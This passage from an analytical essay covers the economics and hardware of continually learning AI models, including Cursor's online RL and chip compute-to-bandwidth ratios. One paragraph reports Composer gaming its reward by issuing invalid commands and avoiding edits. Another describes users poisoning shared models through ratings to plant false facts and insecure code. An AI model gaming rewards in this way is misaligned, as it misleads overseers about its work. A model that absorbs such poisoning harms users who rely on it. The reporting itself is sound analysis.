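4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) for abilities that have got worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor sends the checkpoint to the serving machines, and the next cycle collects data from it.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example of a reward. Cursor's Tab model proposes code that a programmer can accept by pressing a key. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

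0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making suggestions only when it has at least a 25% chance of success. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This method needs data from the current version of the model, because it estimates how that version's behaviour should change. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can update the model again, so it releases new versions several times a day.

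### What each update costs

Training a shared model costs little per user if there are enough users. Suppose an update to a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 5 billion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, that takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 620 hours on one H100 running at a third of its top speed. At $4 an hour, the update costs about $2,500, or a quarter of a cent per user if a million users share it. A nightly update to a private fork would cost each user about a dollar.

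The cost of an update per token depends on the size of the service, though. A group of machines running 16,384 conversations, each at 50 tokens per second, generates about 15 billion tokens in five hours. Charging the update to those tokens would add $0.17 per million, doubling the price in SemiAnalysis's test. Spread over a hundred such groups, the same update would add about 1% to the price. Pooled learning therefore gives the leading providers a further advantage of scale.

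The new weights must then reach the serving machines. Laboratories already do this constantly during reinforcement learning, where some chips generate attempts and others train on them. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes after every step. The network could carry that to each receiving machine in 0.7 seconds, but gathering, converting and loading the weights takes most of the time. Text generation pauses meanwhile. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports that existing software takes tens to hundreds of seconds for models with a trillion weights, largely because it sends everything through one GPU. When 256 training GPUs instead sent their shares directly to the 128 GPUs that needed them, the transfer took 1.3 seconds.

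Sending only the weights that changed helps most when the machines are far apart. For a model with 30 billion weights, *AReaL-DTE* (2026) cut the update time within one cluster from more than 80 seconds to about 12. Over a slow 1-gigabit-per-second link between clusters, it fell from 18 minutes to 71 seconds. While training Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, Cursor compressed each step's changes to a few gigabytes and sent them through ordinary cloud storage to clusters in the United States and Europe.

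A provider with many copies of the model also has to avoid sending the weights to all of them from one machine. Zhu and colleagues found that one GPU could send weights to a single recipient at 825 gigabytes per second, but to eight at only about 104 each. When each machine instead copied the weights from the one before it in a chain, every transfer ran at close to full speed.

Replacing old KV caches could take much more computing time than transferring the new weights. The old caches were computed with the previous weights, so they don't quite match the new ones. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears every cache when new weights arrive, and the model must then reread each unfinished conversation. Reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating one in a full batch. Rereading a 64,000-token conversation therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic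 as 21 minutes of generation at 50 tokens per second.

In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could keep using its old caches after an update. They repeatedly updated an adapter on two small Qwen models and compared the results of old and fresh caches. Reusing old caches could erase most of the model's gains from learning. Of 72 combinations of model and update, 37 allowed full reuse, 18 required recomputing some layers, and 17 required recomputing every layer that the update affected. A program that chose among these options took 93% less time than rereading everything and kept the model's output close to what fresh caches gave.

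The table shows how much these costs would add to the cost of serving at three update intervals. The last column assumes that the 93% saving also holds for a large model whose weights all change, which Cao and colleagues did not test.

| Time between updates | 20-second pause | Rereading every conversation | Rereading with a 93% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.1% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 36% | 2.4% |
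| 10 minutes | 3% | 213% | 15% |

A provider can avoid most of the rereading by letting open conversations finish on machines that still have the old weights. But if old and new machines share a store of caches, a machine with new weights could pick up an old cache. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined three programs that connect the serving software vLLM to such a store. They found that none of the programs recorded which version of the weights had produced a cache, so a mix-up could happen without any warning. The harm depended on the model and the task. Labelling each cache with the version of its weights prevented the mix-ups and added no measurable delay.

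Testing is harder to speed up, because detecting small improvements takes large samples. Cursor runs A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. In one test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%. If half of all edits normally stay and the rise is relative to that half, detecting the rise reliably takes about 30,000 edits in each group. A popular product can collect those quickly, but a small firm training its own model might wait months. How much safety testing each new version needs is a separate question.

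### Products that learn within hours

Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but much less than learning a job.

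Composer's cycle takes about five hours. Besides the rise in lasting edits, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies from users and 10.3% less delay. These gains are modest, but the model had already been trained extensively on simulated coding tasks. Simulations are worst at reproducing the behaviour of the person giving the instructions, which real users supply directly.

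Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era* describes even faster releases for a start-up called Trajectory. New adapters arrive hourly, and Baseten takes about an hour to merge one into its base model, check it and deploy it alongside the old version. The new version takes over only if it does better on live traffic. Baseten sells this service and gives no figures for how much the models improved. Cursor's account makes the speed plausible, but Cursor's five hours include collecting data and training, while Baseten's hour begins after training.

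Trajectory's customers can each have their own model, so the pooling may cover only one company's users. For now, each merged model has to be served as a fork, but Baseten plans to keep the adapters separate and choose one for each request.

The large laboratories have moved more slowly, at least in what they have published. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their approach unusual and say that most providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels, then release a new model every few months. But providers also often collect ratings from ordinary users and periodically train on them, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025).

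A lack of suitable software probably doesn't explain the slower pace. Laguna's developer uses the same serving system for customers and for reinforcement learning, and that system already receives new weights throughout training. Programming also suits fast feedback, because users accept or reject the work within an hour. Evidence of whether a model's medical or legal advice was right might take weeks to arrive, if it arrived at all.

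### Training on the machines that serve users

To learn from a conversation, a separate training cluster first runs the text through the model again to get the activations that training needs, although the serving machines have already computed them. *ALCHEMIST* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this repeated work took 30% to 42% of training time. Its system saves the activations while serving a user and trains on the same machine whenever no requests are waiting.

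Saving all activations would have made generating each token up to 35% slower. Alchemist therefore records activations only while the model reads the prompt, and moves them to the server's ordinary memory if new requests need the space. When a user's request arrives, training pauses at the next layer. With these measures, serving slowed by at most 3%.

Huang and colleagues tested rank-8 adapters on models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights, using a single A100 chip. Training became 1.26 to 1.72 times as fast, and peak memory fell by 33% to 47% with one of the two training methods. The top speedup is about what one would expect, since removing 42% of the work makes a job 1 / 0.58, or 1.72, times as fast. They simulated the user feedback with random data and measured only speed and memory use, so the experiment doesn't show that the models learned anything useful.

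Serving machines have usable idle time because providers keep spare capacity for busy periods. Huang and colleagues put typical use at 60% to 80%. But saved activations match only the weights that produced them, so a provider that frequently updates its model has to use them quickly. Alchemist also stores the activations of only one request at a time.

In *MACE*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) combine serving and training on a small local server, partly so that sensitive data does not have to go to a distant data centre. They argue that such a server may need to retrain every 30 to 60 seconds. On a dataset about harmless answers, a frequently retrained model favoured the preferred answer up to 1.24 times as often as a frozen model, compared with 1.19 times for a model retrained less often. Retraining more often therefore added only a little to the gain.

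### Lessons that a shared model can't safely learn

A law firm can't let its case files train a model that opposing lawyers also use, since models sometimes repeat text from their training data. It might agree to share simpler signals, such as whether a lawyer kept a draft, but these leave out most of what the firm knows. Notes, a private adapter or a model on the firm's own server would keep that knowledge inside the firm, but with the costs worked out earlier.

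Other lessons are harmless to share but true only for some users. If one firm pays its suppliers within 30 days and another within 60, a model trained on both has no single right answer to "When do we pay?" A larger model won't help, because the question doesn't identify the firm. The model needs that information in its prompt or in a part of the model that only that firm uses. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose programming habits differ from those of Cursor's users as a whole.

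Pooled learning also misses lessons that come up only once. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say their training signal is so noisy that they need large batches of interactions to make progress. Such batches can teach habits that matter to thousands of people, but not the kind of instruction an employee might hear once and have to follow for years. Pooled learning is therefore a poor substitute for personal memory, though the two work well together. For example, the shared model can learn how to program while a note lists the files a particular customer never wants touched.

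When the reward is badly designed, every user gets the resulting fault. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Such tricks are easier to spot with real users than in a simulated test, but those users have to put up with the fault until someone fixes it.

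Some users will deliberately teach the model false lessons. Hillel and colleagues showed that a single user with no special access could use only prompts and ratings to teach a model invented facts, false financial news or insecure programming practices. The changes appeared even in conversations unlike the attacker's, while general ability scores stayed about the same, so a provider that checked only those scores would miss the attack.

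The experiments used models with 7 billion weights, and in one of the main tests the attacker supplied a tenth of only 2,000 training examples. A large service would have far more honest feedback to dilute the attack. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, a larger service's size protects it less. Filtering suspicious feedback and limiting each user's influence would help, but would also exclude some honest feedback from people with unusual work.

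### Does learning favour many narrow models?

Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), by O'Neill and Partridge, predicts that the shared general model will give way to thousands and eventually millions of specialists. Its central claim is that "the cost of continual learning scales with generality." The argument begins with two parts of a network connected by an internal signal. One part learns to send signal X for danger, and the other learns to respond to X. If further training makes the first part send Y instead, the second no longer responds correctly. A model that covers many subjects has more of these connections to keep consistent whenever it learns something new.

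On this view, a developer can freely update a model that handles only insurance claims, because it has few other abilities to lose. People likewise keep learning as adults partly because they specialise. A surgeon, for example, doesn't also have to know tax law and fluid dynamics. The developer of a shared model could limit the damage by changing fewer weights or freezing part of the network. But changing even a few weights can affect many subjects, because they rely on the same useful features, and the frozen part can never improve.

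The usual mathematics of training helps to separate what is right in this argument from what is uncertain. Let g₁ be the gradient for a new lesson, the direction in which changing the weights would increase its error fastest. Training takes a small step of size s the opposite way. If g₂ is the gradient for an old skill, the step changes that skill's error by about

−s × (g₁ · g₂)

The new lesson improves the old skill if the two gradients point in similar directions, harms it if they point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect if they are at right angles. Two random directions among a billion weights are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003, and this cosine shrinks as the number of weights grows. Real gradients aren't random, because related skills use the same features, but the random case shows why a larger network has more room to keep its lessons from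 interfering with each other.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites work in which wider networks forgot less on a series of image tasks, partly because the gradients for different tasks were closer to being at right angles to each other. Broad initial training also reduced forgetting more in larger models. Even when performance on an old task falls, the network's earlier layers often keep the relevant information, and retraining the final layers can recover much of the skill. Developers also train large language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one.

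This evidence counts against the claim that generality itself makes learning prohibitively expensive. It isn't conclusive, because most of it comes from short series of tasks, while a deployed model might go through thousands of updates. Networks can also lose their ability to learn new things, and current models are still poor at using one lesson to learn the next faster. O'Neill and Partridge don't measure how the cost rises with generality. Their own appendix describes a study in which a model learned seven tasks in turn. Ordinary fine-tuning caused significant forgetting, but reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses for its pooled updates, preserved the earlier skills almost entirely.

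The forecast also suits Baseten's business. Someone would have to serve, test and replace thousands of changing models, and the company says in the essay that it is building towards this. Those who expect forgetting to disappear have commercial interests too. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" while promoting a new company that builds continually learning agents.

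In another interview for Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides Cursor's serving infrastructure, make a better argument for specialists that does not depend on forgetting. They say that a model's weights have limited capacity, and that devoting all of it to software engineering makes the model better at that work and cheaper to run. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost of $0.44 per coding task for Composer 2.5 in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting in Anthropic's own coding tool. These figures also reflect differences in model size, reasoning effort and pricing, so specialisation explains only part of the gap.

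Composer is also much broader than the specialist models Baseten forecasts. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, a general model, and one version serves programmers at many companies. A specialist model for a whole profession has enough users to fill its batches and enough feedback to test each update, while one for a single insurance office usually lacks both.

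## How have chips and models been designed around large batches?

Most of the estimates so far, from a lone user's 300-fold penalty to the size of a personal adapter, assume a compute-to-bandwidth ratio of about 300. In the lecture Patel hosted, Reiner Pope said this ratio had stayed reasonably stable from Nvidia's A100 chip to its B100, but he gave no figures for individual chips. Nvidia's specifications show that the ratio has recently risen. A falling ratio would have made private weights cheaper relative to shared ones without any advance in how models learn.

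### The ratio across chip generations

Each weight needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so

ratio = (operations per second ÷ 2) ÷ (bytes read per second ÷ bytes per weight)

The GB200, for example, can apply 5,000 trillion weights per second and read 16 trillion half-byte weights per second, which gives a ratio of 313. The table shows the ratio for each of six data-centre chips, from the A100 of 2020 to the Rubin chips now shipping. Each ratio is for the smallest floating-point format that the chip supports in hardware.

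| Chip | Bits per weight | Operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 312 | 2.04 | 80 | 153 |
| H100 | 8 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 295 |
| H200 | 8 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 141 | 206 |
| GB200 | 4 | 10,000 | 8 | 186 | 313 |
| GB300 | 4 | 15,000 | 8 | 288 | 469 |
| Rubin | 4 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 288 | 456 |

Pope's figure fits the H100 and the GB200 well, but the A100's ratio was half as high. The H200's ratio is lower than the H100's because Nvidia kept the same arithmetic units and gave them faster memory, as IntuitionLabs' *Blackwell vs Hopper* explains. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Blackwell Ultra GB300 Amped With 288GB Of HBM3e* reports that the GB300 has 50% more four-bit arithmetic than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, 8 terabytes per second. For models with eight-bit weights, the GB300's ratio is still about 300 because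 its eight-bit speed is the same as the GB200's, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

Rubin's ratio is high in both formats. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference, but that figure assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The table uses 35,000 trillion, the chip's speed without this shortcut.

A ratio of 300 is therefore a fair rule of thumb for the past six years, but too low for the newest chips. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran entirely in four-bit arithmetic on Rubin, its efficient batch size would rise from 9,800 to about 15,000, and a lone user's penalty would rise from 300 to about 460. The private state allowed per user would shrink from 83 megabytes to about 55. That is slightly less than the 59-megabyte cache of a 64,000-token conversation, so there would be no room for an adapter.

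The ratio would have risen much more if weights had stayed the same size. From the A100 to Rubin, arithmetic speed grew 112-fold and memory bandwidth only about 9-fold, but each weight shrank from 16 bits to 4, so the chip reads four times as many weights per byte. Weights can't keep shrinking for long, since a four-bit weight can halve in size only twice before it reaches one bit.

Nvidia also changed Rubin's planned bandwidth repeatedly before the chip shipped. Lockwood records an early plan for 13 terabytes per second, which would give a ratio of about 670 at today's arithmetic speed. By January 2026 Nvidia was promising 22, for a ratio of about 400. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported in October that the company had lowered its targets again. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives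 the new figure as 19.2, with no change in arithmetic speed.

### Why arithmetic outgrows bandwidth

Jacob Cannell gave a physical reason for the imbalance in a comment under *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*. Arithmetic units fill the area of a flat chip, while the connections to memory run through its edge. For a square chip with sides of length L,

arithmetic ∝ L², bandwidth ∝ L, and so ratio ∝ L

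Doubling each side of a chip gives it four times the arithmetic but only twice the bandwidth. Shrinking the transistors has a similar effect, because more of them fit on the chip while its edge stays the same length. Cannell also applies the rule to three-dimensional systems such as the brain, where computation grows with volume and connections with surface area. But a brain doesn't have to fetch its weights, because each synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it.

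Since the A100, bandwidth has grown roughly as this rule predicts. Arithmetic speed rose 112-fold, the square root of which is about 10.6, and bandwidth rose about 9.4-fold. The match is partly a coincidence, because much of the extra speed came from smaller number formats. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about 13 times as fast as the A100.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has helped chip makers keep bandwidth growing. It consists of thin memory chips stacked and joined by vertical wires. The stacks sit beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon that can carry thousands of fine connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board. This fits more memory and wires along each millimetre of the processor's edge. Rubin has eight such stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Each supplies 2.4 terabytes per second, compared with 1 terabyte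 for each of the GB200's eight stacks. Nvidia now joins two large processor chips in one package, which lengthens the edge as well as adding area.

HBM doesn't remove the geometric limit, because data still has to cross the processor's edge. If the memory sat on top of the processor, connections could cover the processor's whole face, and bandwidth would grow with area as arithmetic capacity does. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek asked chip makers for such designs in 2025, but noted that the height of the memory stack would limit its capacity.

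Geometry makes bandwidth expensive, but a chip's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth also depends on how much arithmetic the company chooses to include. Nvidia designed the H20, which has a ratio of 37, for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The low ratio wouldn't help someone with a private fork much, because the H20 has only slightly more bandwidth than the H100, and private weights become cheaper to run only if chips offer more bandwidth for the same money. Most of Nvidia's customers run large batches and can use the extra arithmetic, so it makes commercial sense for Nvidia to keep adding it.

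### What deep learning found to process in parallel

Cannell believes the same imbalance has shaped AI research. In a discussion about running a brain-sized network on a few hundred GPUs, Cannell argued that the chips would waste about 99.9% of their capacity unless they used each weight roughly a thousand times each time they read it. On this view, the largest advances in deep learning came mostly from finding something to process in parallel.

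Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition in the 2010s, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. An image 224 pixels square has about 50,000 positions, so a chip can use a weight up to 50,000 times on one picture. But every part of the image then gets the same treatment, which Cannell considers too restrictive for the higher regions of a brain.

Language networks before the transformer were mostly recurrent, meaning they had to finish processing one word before starting the next. A transformer processes all the words of an existing text in parallel. In exchange, it is less able to build on its own earlier results step by step, a limitation that Cannell also notes.

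A transformer loses this parallelism when it generates text, so the server has to process many users' conversations in parallel instead. Cannell also lists this option and notes that it requires memory for whatever information each instance needs to keep.

The claim fits transformers well, since their inventors presented parallel training as a main advantage. It fits the origin of convolutional networks less well, because researchers didn't design them for the GPUs that later made them successful. They had combined convolution with backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, by 1989, long before anyone trained networks on GPUs.

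*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes that case better. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Most components of deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept them widely. Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which are poor at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. GPUs, developed for video games and films, turned out to be good at them. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

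### How DeepSeek fitted a model to its chips

Once a kind of hardware dominates, developers can design their models for it from the start. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek did this with V3, which it trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips.

V3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1-405B, which has fewer weights but uses all of them for every token. When the model generates text, the full saving requires a very large batch, so the design suits developers who expect many users.

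The H800 also influenced which experts can work together. To comply with export rules, Nvidia had reduced the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The links between servers were about a quarter as fast as that. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore divided the 256 experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on one server, and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers. The faster links inside each server then pass the token on to the right chips. This at least halves the slow traffic in the worst case, but it also prevents the model from using some combinations of experts.

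DeepSeek also trained V3 with eight-bit arithmetic, which the H800 does faster than 16-bit. In trials on two smaller models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training. DeepSeek also designed the model so that a server could split each batch in two and process one half while the other half's data travelled between chips. This keeps the chips from waiting on the network, but only a provider with many simultaneous requests can fill both halves.

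Zhao and colleagues then calculate how far the network limits speed. Suppose that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which the chip sends to nine experts at one byte per number and gets back at two bytes. Over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, this takes

3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 billion ≈ 0.00012 seconds

With two half-batches and 61 layers, that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, so no user can get more than 67 tokens per second. On a GB200 rack, which links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second each, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical maximums, and the second assumes that computation would keep up with the network, but the difference shows why a developer of mixture-of-experts models would want more chips on fast links.

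Mixture-of-experts models also have an advantage for people who run them alone, because each token uses only a small part of the weights. A server with one consumer GPU can run V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. It costs about $10,000, or about $7 a day over four years, before electricity. In the earlier example, keeping a private fork of the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro loaded on four GB300s cost $384 a day. The cheaper server is far slower, however, and lacks the memory to train all the weights.

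### How Nvidia fits its chips to the models

Nvidia has in turn adapted its hardware to these models. Its racks now link 72 GPUs closely enough to work almost as one machine, a design that Tom's Hardware connects with the shift from models that use every weight to mixture-of-experts models. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 805-gigabyte file. Nvidia lists 13.4 terabytes for a GB200 rack, and a GB300 rack has more than 20. One copy of the model takes up about 4% of the GB300 rack's memory, leaving nearly all the rest for users' KV caches. Linking more chips therefore allows a larger batch to share one copy.

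The chips themselves are also being changed to suit the same models. Nvidia says that the GB300 does softmax, a step in the attention calculation of transformers, twice as fast as its predecessor. The chip gained speed in four-bit arithmetic by giving up speed in other formats. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* shows the speed for eight-bit integers falling from 4,500 trillion operations per second to 300 trillion within one generation. A method that depended on that format would run far slower on the newer chip.

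Nvidia also uses mixture-of-experts models to advertise Rubin. It bases its claim of a tenfold cut in inference cost on Kimi-K2-Thinking and its training claim on a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion weights. A chip team that has to improve such figures has little reason to devote chip area to other kinds of network.

Demand for speed, however, favors small batches. Nvidia's *Building for the Rising Complexity of Agentic Systems with Extreme Co-Design* describes a 33-minute coding session in which one main agent called on sub-agents 225 times. Agents that wait for each other need fast replies, but speeding up each reply on ordinary GPUs sharply reduces total output. Nvidia therefore sells racks of a different kind of chip to work alongside Rubin. Customers who pay for speed are creating a market for hardware that works well with small batches, even though few of them want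 private weights.

Researchers can influence chip design too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware before it is widely available, partly because useful software gives manufacturers a reason to build the hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that as chips become more specialised for transformers, alternatives such as text diffusion may not get a fair trial. Text diffusion is a debatable example, because it refines many tokens at once and would give a chip serving one user more computation to do each time it reads the weights.

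### Has continual learning lost the hardware lottery?

Hooker mentions lifelong learning as one way brains differ from today's networks. People keep and refine skills for decades, while networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting. She suggests that the next breakthrough may need a different combination of hardware and algorithm, and that the field could be in another hardware lottery without knowing it.

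Her example of a design that lost is capsule networks, an alternative for image recognition meant to understand better how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are built for large matrix multiplications. Continual learning doesn't have this problem for a single network, because a model that keeps training uses the same operations as it did in its initial training. It runs inefficiently on this hardware only when many users each need their own changed copy.

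That makes it possible to separate the two explanations. Pooled learning keeps one set of weights, so it batches as well as a frozen model does. If hardware were the main obstacle, pooled systems should already be learning whole jobs from their users, but Cursor's published gains are small. Agents that keep short notes face no hardware penalty either, yet those in *Continual Learning Bench* still fell far short of the possible improvement. Hooker also cites descriptions of catastrophic forgetting from 1989, before these chips existed and before anyone served language models in large batches.

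Hardware may still have slowed the search for better methods. *Dynamic Evaluation*, for example, attributes the decline of training during use in part to cloud companies' preference for throughput. Learning in many small steps, as animals do, is also inefficient on GPUs because each step rewrites the weights. Researchers can test this cheaply on small networks, but small networks forget the most. A method that works only on very large models could go unnoticed because few people can afford to test it. Cannell's point about transformers suggests that hardware had a deeper influence, on the choice of architecture. The field chose an architecture that processes text in parallel over one that changes its internal state at every step, though the latter might have been a more natural starting point for a system that learns as it goes.

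None of this shows that a good method for continual learning already exists and lacks only suitable chips. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The evidence from pooled learning and notes is more direct, and it suggests that continual learning lags mainly because the methods do not yet work well. Hardware has more influence on which methods spread first, because those that leave most weights shared can run on machines that providers already own.

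A good method that needed private weights would still have to wait for suitable chips. Hooker wrote that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and cited an estimate that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. The largest AI companies can now easily afford this, but the development time is harder to reduce, and a manufacturer needs some confidence that demand will last. Adapters could provide evidence of that demand on existing chips. If customers kept paying for larger adapters because small ones had run out of capacity, a manufacturer would have a reason to design chips for private weights.

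## What hardware would make separately learning AIs cheap, and how soon could it come?

Hardware would have to meet three requirements to make a private fork as cheap to use as a shared model. It would have to run efficiently at a batch size of one, which means a compute-to-bandwidth ratio near 1. It would need cheap memory, because a fork takes up space even when it isn't in use. And it would have to allow frequent rewriting of the fork's weights, because the fork couldn't learn otherwise.

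The human brain meets all three. In *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, Erdil compares it with Nvidia's H100, which may do about as many operations per second but uses about 30 times the power. Storing the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take about 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips would draw 875 kilowatts and cost $5,000 an hour at the price used earlier, and they could read the whole network only about 40 times per second.

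*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that the brain stores far less information than its synapse count suggests. The essay first put the limit at about 10 gigabytes, the amount a person would accumulate by keeping 100 bits per second for 25 years. A later correction raised it to 100 gigabytes, partly because Kim Peek had reportedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word. A gaming graphics card can read 10 gigabytes about 100 times per second. If a capable learner were that small, one person could afford to run it alone. A data centre could still serve a shared copy of the same network for far less per token, but the difference might be only cents.

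The essay also suggests why the brain might use so many synapses to store so little information. Each synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so a piece of information used in a thousand calculations may require a thousand synapses. A convolutional network can use one edge detector everywhere in a picture, but each patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn its own. Hardware that computes inside its memory could also have to store the same information many times.

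The table compares the main candidates with Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

| Hardware | Compute-to-bandwidth ratio | Efficient for one user | Cheap storage for a fork | Frequent rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 456 | No | Partly | Yes |
| Groq 3 | 4 | Nearly | No | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 0.74 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memory stacked on the processor | No product figures | Better than a GPU | Depends on the height of the stack | Yes |
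| High-bandwidth flash | Similar to a GPU | No | Yes | No |
| Analog computing in memory | About 1 | Yes | Not yet | With difficulty |
| Weights fixed in silicon | About 1 | Yes | No, each fork needs its own chips | No |

### Keeping the weights on the processor

Cerebras and Groq fill much of the processor with SRAM, a fast memory made from the same transistors as the arithmetic units, whereas a GPU relies on separate memory chips. Cerebras makes each WSE-3 processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other companies would cut into dozens of chips.

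Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras*, report that this processor reads 21,000 terabytes per second and performs 15,600 trillion 16-bit operations per second. (The 125,000 trillion that Cerebras (2024) advertises assumes that the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications.) A 16-bit weight takes two bytes and two operations, so

ratio = (15,600 ÷ 2) ÷ (21,000 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.74

Nvidia's figures for Groq 3, the chip it sells alongside Rubin, imply a ratio of about 4 with 8-bit weights. At ratios this low, one conversation can keep a chip almost fully busy, so on-chip memory largely solves the bandwidth problem.

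But storage is much more expensive on Cerebras hardware. One wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so the 805-gigabyte file of DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs at least 19 wafers, and the KV cache needs some space too. Xie and colleagues calculate that 24 Cerebras systems cost as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300. The 24 systems hold about 1 terabyte, while the five racks hold about 100. A provider could therefore keep 90 private forks on GPUs for the price of keeping one on Cerebras hardware.

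A lone user would get very fast output for this money, but each token would be expensive. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) expect the company's newest system to generate nearly 4,000 tokens per second for each user of a frontier model, at about the same hardware cost as its predecessor. If 24 of these systems cost $1,440 an hour, the price of renting five GB300 racks at $4 per chip per hour, the lone user would pay about $100 per million tokens. Running the same fork on four GPUs would cost about $10 per million tokens, at a ninth of the speed.

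The wafers are poor value for a single conversation because each one holds different layers of the model. A token has to pass through them in turn, so only one of the 24 wafers works at a time. Running 24 conversations at once could keep them all busy, which would cut the price to about $4 per million tokens, less than the $7 that a firm of 50 would pay on GPUs. On-chip memory could therefore suit a small team whose agents work around the clock, at a batch size hundreds of times smaller than a GPU needs.

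Learning also needs more memory than the wafers have. The 25.6 terabytes for training every weight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill about 580 wafers. A developer could keep the running averages in cheaper memory outside the wafers, but each wafer of the older system can exchange only 150 gigabytes of data per second with external devices. Loading 25.6 terabytes into 24 wafers would take about seven seconds, and writing it back would take another seven, which is fast enough for a nightly update but too slow for learning from every sentence.

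Cerebras also can't count on SRAM getting smaller. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* lists 18 gigabytes for the first wafer in 2019 and 40 for the second in 2021. The third, in 2024, had 44, and The Next Platform notes that its bandwidth rose only 5%. The 2026 system runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed and still has 44 gigabytes. Arithmetic circuits have kept shrinking, but SRAM cells have almost stopped, so adding memory to a wafer now leaves less room for arithmetic.

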